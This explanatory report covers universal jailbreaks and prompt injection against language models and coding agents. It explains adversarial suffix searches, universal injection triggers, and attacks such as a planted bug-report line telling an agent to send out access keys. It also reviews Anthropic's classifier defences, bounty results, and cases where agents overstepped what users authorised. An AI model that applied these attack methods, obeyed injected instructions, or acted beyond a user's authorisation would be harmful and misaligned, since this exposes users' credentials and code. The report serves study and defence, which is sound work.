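# Universal jailbreaks and prompt injection of AI coding agents

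## What a universal jailbreak is, and how it differs from prompt injection

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop people from using them for serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. They train the models to refuse such requests. Some also run safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs, outputs or internal signals and block forbidden content. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what these safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works for most forbidden requests in one or more domains, with little or no change between requests. A single-task bypass works for one request or action, and the attacker has to redesign it for the next.

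In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read on someone else's behalf, such as a file, a web page, or the output of a tool, and the system follows them against that person's interests. People often confuse prompt injection with universal jailbreaks, partly because both end with a model doing something it shouldn't.

### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants an answer that the developer's safeguards are meant to block. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes how the institute's staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that violate a company's policies. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

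In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses an AI system to score job applications, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the system to approve it. The recruiter has asked for nothing improper, but the candidate's text steers the system. Security specialists often call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the system.

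Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the CV as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process separates commands from data. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved it with queries that keep the form's contents separate from the commands, so the database never executes what the user typed. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because they have no such separation to enforce. He wants designers to assume that the model is "inherently confusable" and limit what it can do when confused.

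The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" and later complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). His test for injection, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. This test is a little broader than asking who attacks whom, because it also covers a user who types hostile text into an app to override the developer's instructions.

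Published work uses the terms even more loosely. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) uses "direct prompt injection" for hostile instructions that arrive through the main input channel, which includes much of what others call jailbreaking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists prompt injection among the most successful strategies in a public contest where the only attackers were the users themselves. Those attacks were jailbreaks if the distinction depends on who the attacker is. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and separates jailbreaks from attacks that take control of a model's behaviour. It acknowledges that real attacks often have several goals, and it classifies each attack by its main one.

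Not every third-party attack on an agent is a prompt injection. In August 2026, Willison described how the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run hostile code from a downloaded archive. A reader objected that the model had never followed a malicious instruction and had just done its work in an environment that someone had booby-trapped. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack" instead.

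### Universality as a fraction

Definitions of "universal" leave a lot to judgement. The UK AI Security Institute means an attack that works across "a range of malicious requests" on a given model. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model that the company released that June, a universal jailbreak is a prompt that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors". A fraction is easier to reason with. Take one attack *a* and a set *Q* of forbidden requests. Then:

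U(a) = (number of requests in Q on which a succeeds) ÷ (number of requests in Q)

Suppose Q holds ten requests from one domain, and the model refuses all of them when a user asks plainly. Attack A gets the model to answer one, so U(A) = 0.1. Attack B gets it to answer nine, so U(B) = 0.9. Almost anyone would call A a single-task bypass and B a universal jailbreak.

The gap between the two attacks matters more when a harmful project needs several answers. If it needs four of the ten, Attack A supplies at most one of them, and the attacker has to invent at least three more bypasses. Attack B supplies all four unless the one request it fails on is among them. Of the 210 ways to pick four requests from ten, 126 avoid that request, so B does the entire job 60% of the time and leaves one gap otherwise. Anthropic makes the same point in a draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks: where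 harm depends on completing several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover them all. Davies explains the word "universal" in the same way in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's testing. He contrasts a one-off toxic remark with a "recipe" that someone can reuse over the many interactions that a harmful process takes.

U(a) measures a single attack, so ten different single-task bypasses could together answer all ten requests while none scored above 0.1. Something close to this happened in Anthropic's 2025 contest. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, and the company judged that two of them had done so without a universal jailbreak. The safeguards failed on every question in all four cases. But someone with B has a decent chance of getting an answer to an eleventh request in the same domain, whereas someone with ten separate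 bypasses may have to start again.

The fraction also depends on every choice made in measuring it, beginning with what Q contains. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful categories. An attack could easily score 0.9 on a mixed list and zero on the biological part of it. The UK AI Security Institute also found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without an attack. Including such requests in Q inflates the score of every attack tested on it.

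To judge whether a jailbreak succeeds, the institute's testers look for answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, which is a much higher bar than getting the model to agree to answer. Testers also have to decide how much an attack can change and still count as the same attack. One of the four winners in the Anthropic contest had to rework the prompt substantially for some questions and supply parts of the answer for the last one, and Anthropic called that jailbreak borderline.

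What U(a) leaves out is cost. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems that came out six months apart. It broke the earlier one in ten minutes with an attack that was already public, and the later one only after more than seven hours of expert work on a new attack. Both efforts ended in a universal jailbreak of similar strength, so a report of breadth alone would have hidden most of the improvement. (If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can strip out its refusals cheaply, and there is little reason to hunt for a jailbreak of any kind.)

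Testers choose how high U(a) must be for an attack to count as universal. Their thresholds vary from success on every question on a list to success across a loosely specified range.

### Three meanings of "universal"

So far, "universal" has described an attack that gets one model to comply with many forbidden requests. Writers also use the word for an attack that works on many models, which is a kind of transfer. For agents, it could also mean that the same text works wherever the agent reads it, whether in the user's message, a project file, a web page or a tool's output.

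None of these guarantees either of the others, as three more invented attacks show. All three succeed in the base case, where request 1 reaches model 1 in a message from the user. Each column of the table changes one part of the base case and keeps the other two the same.

| Attack | Requests (of 10) | Models (of 4) | Places of entry (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad across requests | 9 | 1 | 1 |
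| Broad across models | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Broad across places of entry | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Every case in the table is plausible. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions research that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. If jailbreaks that work across many requests also worked across models, we would expect the research to have found them in all four. Conversely, an attack might fool every model on the market by exploiting one particular request's resemblance to ordinary homework, but be useless for any other request.

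The evidence about places of entry is less direct, but it supports the same conclusion. Willison summarises a study from August 2026 in which models were much more likely to follow instructions that appeared in their own reasoning traces, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models rely more on a text's style than on the markers around it to identify who is speaking. Willison reports that when the researchers rewrote attack text to say the same thing in a different style, its average success fell from 61% to 10%. If position and style matter that much, success in a chat window is weak evidence of what the same words would do in a code comment, so they need to be tested there too.

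### What a coding agent can reach

Maloyan and Namiot divide AI coding tools into three generations: autocomplete from about 2020, chat assistants from 2022, and agents from 2024. A coding agent takes a task from its user, such as fixing a failing test, and works through it with little supervision. It reads the project's code repository, edits files, runs commands, searches the web and calls outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Some agents can also change their own settings. Unless someone has restricted the agent, its commands can do roughly what the developer's own commands could.

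An attacker can put hostile text in anything the agent reads, such as a source file, a configuration file, project documentation, a bug report, a search result or a tool description. The weakest attacker that Maloyan and Namiot consider can only post such text where an agent might come across it, and has no access to private repositories or the user's machine. Even this attacker may have ambitious goals. The harmful action an attacker wants from the agent is called the payload, and Maloyan and Namiot group payloads by aim: stealing code or credentials, planting a backdoor in the software, gaining higher privileges, disrupting the work, or securing lasting access.

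Hostile text must get past two barriers before the agent carries out the payload. The first is the hijack barrier, which the text passes if the agent mistakes it for an instruction instead of treating it as information about the project. The second is the refusal barrier, because an agent that accepts the instruction may still refuse to act on it, just as it might if its own user had asked. Suppose a bug report contains a hidden line telling the agent to send the project's access keys to an outside address. The attack fails at the hijack barrier if the agent treats the line as suspicious and carries on with the bug, and at the refusal barrier if the agent takes the line as part of its job but won't send the keys.

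The two barriers rely on different defences. Developers strengthen the hijack barrier by training models to rank their real instructions above text that only looks like an instruction, or by marking outside text as data. David C lists both among current lines of research. Refusal training and safeguard classifiers strengthen the refusal barrier, which is the one a jailbreak is meant to defeat. The strength of that barrier depends a good deal on the payload. Agents routinely run setup scripts and read configuration files, so a payload that resembles this work may meet no resistance.

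The two barriers may not fail independently, because one weakness could lower both. The mechanism that Ye and his colleagues describe, a model misidentifying the source of text, can produce jailbreaks as well as injections. Willison recounts how text in the style of a model's private reasoning got a model to override its safety training on a drug-making request, with no third party involved. It is still useful to distinguish the barriers because an experiment on one doesn't measure the other.

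Jailbreaks and prompt injections matter more for agents than for chatbots because a person still has to do something with the text a chatbot produces, while a coding agent can act on its own. According to David C, the impact of an injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. On a developer's machine, that can include using SSH keys (which log in to other computers) and credentials for cloud services, and Willison endorses Rehberger's advice to keep both out of an agent's reach. An agent that holds such credentials and runs commands unattended could copy them off the machine, or alter code that other people's software depends on, before anyone has looked at its work.

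## Adversarial suffixes: how one string can work on many requests

Before 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and the results were brittle. Automatic search had worked well for fooling image classifiers, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly and check whether the change helped. Words don't allow such small adjustments, and some researchers who tried to automate attacks on language models reported finding no reliable ones.

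*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a search that worked. It produces an adversarial suffix, a short and mostly unintelligible string that a user adds to the end of a forbidden request. The researchers wanted one suffix that would work on any request, so they built that aim into the score that the search optimized.

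### Scoring a suffix for breadth

The score couldn't reward one particular harmful answer, because a request has many possible answers and an answer to one request is no use for the next. The researchers looked only at how the reply begins. They scored a suffix by how likely it made the model to open with a phrase that agrees to the request, on the theory that a model that has started to comply will usually continue. For a suffix *s*, the quantity to minimise is:

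L(s) = − Σₘ Σᵢ log Pₘ(yᵢ | xᵢ + s)

Here xᵢ is the i-th harmful request, yᵢ is an opening that agrees to it, and Pₘ is the probability that model *m* assigns to that opening given the request and the suffix. The sums run over all the requests and models in the search.

Because the loss is logarithmic, a suffix that fails on one request scores badly even if it works very well on another. Suppose that, on one model, suffix A raises the chance of an agreeable opening to 0.9 for the first request but only 0.001 for the second, while suffix B raises it to 0.3 for both. A has the higher average chance, but its total loss is about 7.0, compared with 2.4 for B, so the search ranks B higher.

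Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix for each of two small open models, using 25 harmful requests, and then tested it on 100 others. The suffix for Vicuna-7B worked on 98% of the new requests, and the one for Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84%. These figures are U(a) for the two suffixes, with the 100 new requests as Q. On Llama-2, the universal suffix did better than suffixes tailored to single requests. When the researchers ran a separate search for each request, only 56% of the searches succeeded. However, they counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, which is a far less demanding standard than the accurate answers that the UK AI Security Institute looks for.

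The researchers then tried suffixes from open models on commercial ones, using 388 new requests. The middle column below shows the best result for any single suffix. In the last column, a request counts as broken if at least one of four suffixes worked.

| Model | No attack | Best single string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
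| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, slightly above its own results table.)

The last column, which made the paper's reputation, measures a collection of attacks rather than a single one. Only GPT-3.5 had a universal jailbreak here, if that means one attack that works on most requests by itself. Zou and colleagues suspect that attacks on Vicuna transferred better to the GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that running the search for longer could reduce success on the commercial models, a sign that the suffix was fitting quirks of the models used in the search.

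### Why some suffixes generalise

The formula explains why a search over many requests finds broad suffixes, but not why a suffix made for a single request sometimes works on hundreds of others. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 suffixes for Google's Gemma2-2B, each from one request, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers repeated the main measurements on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

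Their explanation depends on how a chat model receives a message. After the user's text, the software adds a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. The model therefore processes the request, the suffix and the formatting tokens, in that order, before it begins to write. At each token, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. By the last formatting token, the model has gathered the information it will use to choose its first word.

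To find out which path mattered, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens, which made nearly all of them fail. Blocking the suffix's other paths stopped them only occasionally. The block might have worked only by keeping the suffix from producing an agreeable first word, so the researchers repeated the test with an agreeable opening already in place. For most suffixes, the block still defeated more than 60% of the jailbreaks.

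They also ran the reverse test. They paired failed attempts with successful ones on the same request, 300 pairs in total, and copied the attention output at the formatting tokens from the success into the failure. In most pairs, the failed attempt then succeeded. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that this path causes the jailbreak, at least for this kind of suffix on Gemma2.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much of the attention output at the last formatting token came from the suffix. They call a very large share "hijacking", but this report uses "dominance" to avoid confusion with hijacking an agent. The optimised suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other text in the same position, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the request's contribution shrank to almost nothing in some layers. This suggests why a suffix might work on many requests. If it outweighs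 the request just as the model begins its reply, the content of the request matters less. The model can presumably still attend to the request as it writes, which would keep the reply on topic.

More universal suffixes dominated more. The rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 across 350 suffixes on Gemma2, in the layer where the link was strongest, and 0.62 across 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5. The pattern held when only refused attempts were counted, so dominance isn't just a by-product of success. Favouring dominance while making new suffixes raised average universality from 11% to 21% on Gemma2, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5. Dominance seems to be part of the explanation, but a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained. Handwritten jailbreaks showed much less dominance, so they may work in some other way.

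Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the finding to build a defence. For every message, harmful or not, they took the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the formatting tokens and cut them to a tenth of their strength. They tested this on 1,500 attack prompts per model, assembled so that 60% would succeed without the defence. Success fell to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell by one percentage point or less. Scores on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with a reference model's, fell by about one to two points.

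That defence needs few resources, but it may not last. The researchers tested it on suffixes they had made against undefended models, and an attacker who knew about the defence could search for suffixes that rely on many weaker links. The defence also requires access to the model's internals, so a developer could install it but a company that rents the model through an interface could not.

### Universal triggers for prompt injection

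A user who attacks a chatbot knows what they will ask, so a universal suffix saves them work but isn't essential. Someone who plants text in a web page usually doesn't know what the victim will ask the system to do with that page, or what else the system will be reading, so the injected string has to work across many contexts to be of much use. Two papers from March 2024 adapted the suffix search to this problem, but they use "universal" in different senses.

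In *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on a single model, Llama-2-7B. For each of 15 attacker goals, they varied the user's instruction and the accompanying data across seven ordinary language tasks, such as summarising text and detecting spam. They reported an average success rate of about 50% with only five training examples, compared with zero for the handwritten injections they tested.

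The average combines an 81% success rate when the attacker wanted the same fixed reply every time with a rate of about 35% when the reply also had to address what the user had asked. The second case is more worrying in practice, since a user is more likely to notice a reply that ignores the question. In the previous section's terms, the string is broad across contexts but narrow across payloads, because the search in Liu and colleagues' study builds the attacker's goal into it. An attacker with a new goal has to run the search again.

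In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) looked for injections that would work with many payloads and many surrounding prompts. They split an injection into a payload and a "trigger", the text around the payload that gets the model to treat it as an instruction. The trigger stays fixed while the payload and the surrounding prompt change, which makes it an early injection template. For the search, they drew payloads from about 50,000 everyday instructions and prompts from roughly a million combinations. They then tested the triggers on four open models, using 100 prompts and payloads that the search hadn't seen. The success rate on Llama-3-8B was about 95%.

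Pasquini and colleagues call a trigger universal if, for every payload and every prompt, the model's output is equivalent to what it would produce if someone had simply asked it to carry out the payload. Such a trigger always gets past the hijack barrier, but the model may still refuse the payload if it would have refused the same request from its own user. The payloads in the experiment were tasks like answering questions and writing code, so refusals would rarely have come up. The experiment therefore showed that one trigger can carry many instructions past the hijack barrier on small models, but left open what happens when the model has learned to reject the instruction.

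### From small open models to closed ones

Nearly all of these results come from models that anyone can download, most with no more than a few billion parameters. The search requires access to a model's internals, which developers of closed models don't allow. An attacker's best hope against a closed model is to make a string on an open model and try it on the closed one.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They adapted the suffix search to agents that handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and team chat in a simulated workplace. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. They generated attack strings using Qwen3-4B, some for a single task and some meant to work across tasks, then tested them unchanged on seven other models.

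| Model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (where the strings came from) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

(The first row is high because the researchers replayed only strings that had already worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.)

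The universal strings worked less well than the single-task ones on the original model but better on other Qwen models, so training a string on many tasks seems to help it transfer within the family. Almost none of the strings worked on the closed models outside the family, which date from 2025. Their 2026 successors are probably no easier to fool with strings from a four-billion-parameter model, but this experiment didn't test them.

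Other recent results are mostly consistent with this. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an improved suffix, made on Vicuna-7B, that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but much less often on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. Better search methods have evidently helped most against a model that was already easy to attack in 2023. Among open models, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes made on a better-aligned model worked on a less aligned one more often than the reverse. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested conversational attacks instead of suffixes and also found that success on weaker models didn't necessarily carry over to stronger ones. It recommends using larger open models as stand-ins for closed targets. An attacker who did so might get higher success rates than the Qwen3-4B figures.

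Even a small change to a model can stop a suffix from working. *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes almost never transferred in either direction between a base model and a version with a small set of added weights. But those weights were part of a defence against suffix attacks, so ordinary updates may have less effect.

Safeguard classifiers are another obstacle, because the formula rewards a suffix for changing what the model writes, not for getting the answer past a classifier. Gibberish is also easy to spot, and Liu and colleagues concede that their strings do badly against filters that look for improbable text. An attacker could search for a string that works against both the model and the classifier, but would need a good stand-in for each.

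A closed model that resists imported strings can still be vulnerable to universal attacks written in readable language. Hofer and colleagues also had GPT-5 write readable injections and revise them after seeing how the target responded. Against GPT-5 itself, the universal version succeeded in only 4.7% of runs, but over repeated attempts it worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs. The attacker had to query the target many times, and the attack never worked on the travel tasks, a kind of work the researchers had kept out of the search.

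Suffixes remain a practical threat to agents that run on open models. An attacker can't remove the refusal behavior from a copy that someone else is running, but can download the same model, find suffixes that work on it, and use them against the running copy. The Qwen results suggest that a smaller model from the same family may be enough for finding them.

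## Anthropic's classifiers and the search for a universal jailbreak

An adversarial suffix is meant to overcome a model's own refusals. In January 2025, Anthropic described a second line of defence for Claude, called Constitutional Classifiers, designed to stop universal jailbreaks in particular. It also offered prizes to anyone who could find such a jailbreak.

The paper defines a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets detailed, specific harmful information on "the vast majority of queries" in a domain. The first tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Reliability and detail matter because Anthropic worried most about people without scientific training, who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one and wouldn't get far with general knowledge.

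### How the classifiers are made

Developers begin with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts topics into permitted and forbidden. The one for chemical weapons, for example, forbids advice on purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of school chemistry. A version of Claude that hasn't been trained to refuse requests then writes questions and answers on both kinds of topic. To add variety, the developers use software to translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks. Each example comes from a known rule, so the developers know whether to label it harmful or harmless. If a new threat emerges, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

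They use the examples to train two classifiers, which are themselves language models. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier checks the reply while Claude is writing it, and produces a new score after every token:

pₜ = estimated probability that the full reply is harmful, given its first t tokens

If pₜ passes a fixed threshold at any point, the system cuts the reply off. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations. The cutoff also has to come early, because the system can't take back what the user has already read. In about 1.2% of the 10,000 jailbreak attempts Anthropic checked, harmful information got out before the cutoff.

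### The bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it worked on. For each question, Anthropic had a checklist of technical details drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as that model's typical answer. Anthropic estimates that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, though it usually cites "over 3,000 hours", which is near the bottom of the estimate's range.

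None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. One seemed to, but only because a bug had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier raised an alarm. Nine reports passed more than six questions. Anthropic thinks many of the high scores were inflated, because participants had reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or had drawn out long, rambling answers that scored points by covering a lot of ground. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed more than five.

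The bounty showed that classifiers could hold off a large group of attackers, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which would have made it useless as a product.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, with a much longer list of permitted topics, and tested it automatically. The researchers combined known jailbreak techniques into prompts about chemical weapons and discarded any that failed even on a model with no refusal training. According to Anthropic, 86% of 10,000 such prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

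The automated test had a lower pass mark than the bounty, since an answer needed to cover only a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer. This makes 4.4% look like a cautious figure. But unlike a person, a fixed set of prompts can't adapt when the system blocks it.

People did adapt their attacks when Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged them to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants did over the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a clear universal jailbreak. The other three were the borderline case and the two narrower successes described earlier. The company paid the four winners $55,000 in total. It estimates that the 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on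 the challenge altogether.

The demonstration took roughly the same effort as the bounty but ended differently. One likely reason is that its participants could send an answer to an automatic grader and learn at once whether it was detailed enough, whereas most participants in the bounty had one retry after feedback. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to test an answer by following its instructions, which is slow and difficult. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated accounts that kept setting them off. These are fair reasons to think that the demonstration was easier than a real attack, but a real attacker might have months rather than a week.

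### What the second version changed

Further testing exposed a weakness in running two classifiers separately. Some attacks scattered a forbidden request through harmless-looking material, so the prompt didn't resemble a request. Others got Claude to disguise its answer, so the reply looked innocent to a classifier that had no access to the question.

Such attacks also make the model perform worse. Anthropic tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap is a bad sign for defenders because it suggests that attackers could find other disguises that lower the score even less.

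The second version, which Anthropic published in January 2026, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that checks each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found serious attacks about half as often as before, but the system cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, the researchers first added a cheap classifier that screened every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. They then replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run because it takes a weighted sum of numbers Claude already computes as it writes.

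In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Combining the probe with the classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other.

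The table compares the four designs. To count, an answer again needed at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Anthropic calls an attack "high-risk" if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk attacks | Attacks answering all eight | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
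| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. None of them got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an undefended model would give.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post that accompanied the paper, reports an added computing cost of about 1% and an 87% fall in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The paper shows a smaller improvement, because its implementation of the first design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. All these rates are low, and the 0.05% includes any refusals that were justified. The fall in cost is the bigger achievement,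 because a company will be tempted to switch off a safeguard that adds a quarter to its computing bill.

### All of the questions, or most of them

Anthropic's definition requires success on the vast majority of queries, but the bounty counted only attacks that got answers to every test question. Suppose an attack works on 90% of the requests in a domain, so U(a) = 0.9, and the test questions are a random sample from that domain. The probability that it gets answers to all ten questions is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With eight questions, the probability is 43%. An attack that comfortably meets the definition would therefore fail the test more often than it passed. It would get answers to more than five of eight questions 96% of the time, so the count of high-risk attacks matches the definition better.

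Real questions also vary in difficulty. In the first bounty, more than 30 reports passed the easiest question and only four passed the hardest. Under a rule that required passing all ten questions, at most four reports could have qualified.

Anthropic's description of a universal jailbreak has varied too. Anthropic (2025), announcing a later bounty of up to $25,000, described it as one that works "across many topics". The 2026 paper requires only "a majority of target queries". By that standard, the high-risk attack on the final version counts as universal, at least if half of an unguarded model's detail is enough, and so do the nine reports in the first bounty that passed more than six questions. If an attack has to match the unguarded model's detail, no report on the prototype meets even the majority standard, because none got beyond five questions out of ten.

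Willison objected to the all-questions goal when the first paper came out. He thought that a jailbreak covering only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The best reply is in the paper's appendix, where Anthropic models a harmful project as N steps that must all succeed. With an unguarded model's help, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With half the detail, it succeeds 50% of the time. The most successful participant in the bounty, pooling every report they submitted, got full detail on six questions out of ten. The model assumes that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, which gives each step a success rate of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of finishing is then:

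0.95ᴺ with an unguarded model, and 0.77ᴺ with a guarded one

The classifiers cut the chance of success on a ten-step project from 60% to 7%. For 50 steps, the paper reports that they cut it by a factor of about 100,000. But they barely help on a single step, where the chance only falls from 95% to 77%.

Anthropic presents this model as an illustration. It favors the classifiers by assuming that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets one try at each, whereas a real attacker whose experiment failed could go back and ask what went wrong. Still, the model shows that Willison's objection is stronger when one answer can do the damage, because a partial jailbreak is then a much more serious failure than when the attacker needs dozens of answers.

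### What a failed search can show

Whether testers find a universal jailbreak depends on who is looking and for how long. Bounty participants sent the two-stage classifier 569,000 queries without finding an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. Anthropic mentions in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that an automated method produced universal jailbreaks against systems guarded by Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. It says it told both companies before publication and that they developed mitigations.

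The final version has also had less testing than the older designs. Attackers found a complete jailbreak for the first design about once every 174,000 queries. If the final version were no stronger, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, with a 32% chance of finding none. The drop in high-risk attacks is somewhat better evidence, because at the first design's rate the chance of seeing one or fewer in 198,000 queries is about 12%.

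This arithmetic assumes that every query is an equal and independent try, which is crude because attackers learn as they go. It also ignores rule changes that should have made attackers more effective. Those who attacked the final version had practice questions with the grading checklists and a top prize of $35,000, and more of the money was reserved for attacks that answered most or all of the questions. Their failure therefore deserves more weight than the query count suggests. A universal jailbreak of the final version would probably take a skilled person a lot of work to find, but one may still exist. Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

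### Why a harmful command can get through

All of these tests measured what Claude would tell its user. Anthropic acknowledges that it studied a chatbot with preset questions and that the classifiers might perform differently elsewhere. A more basic problem for coding agents is that the classifiers learn to block only what their constitution forbids. The constitution for chemical weapons lists hacking into a computer system, writing a virus and creating ransomware among the topics that the classifier should treat as harmless. Anthropic deliberately leaves these to other safeguards, because a chemical weapons classifier that also reacted to every other kind of wrongdoing would refuse far too much. Anthropic likewise described the protections introduced with Claude Opus 4 as "narrowly focused" on weapons-related tasks.

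Later safeguards cover some computer crime. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists ransomware development and mass data theft among the activities that those models' safeguards block, and the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 target similar activities. These safeguards would stop some payloads, but not necessarily those that resemble an agent's routine work. The command to upload a settings file may be identical whether the user asked for the upload or the instruction came from a stranger's bug report, so a classifier can't tell routine work from theft without information about what the user wanted.

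Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate classifier that checks, before the agent acts, whether the user authorised the action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but none of the files or web pages the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't influence it directly. A second safeguard scans incoming material and warns the agent about possible injections.

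Anthropic tuned the authorisation check mainly for agents that overstep with no attacker involved. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of this kind, most often because it wrongly classified something the user had said as permission. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to an outsider.

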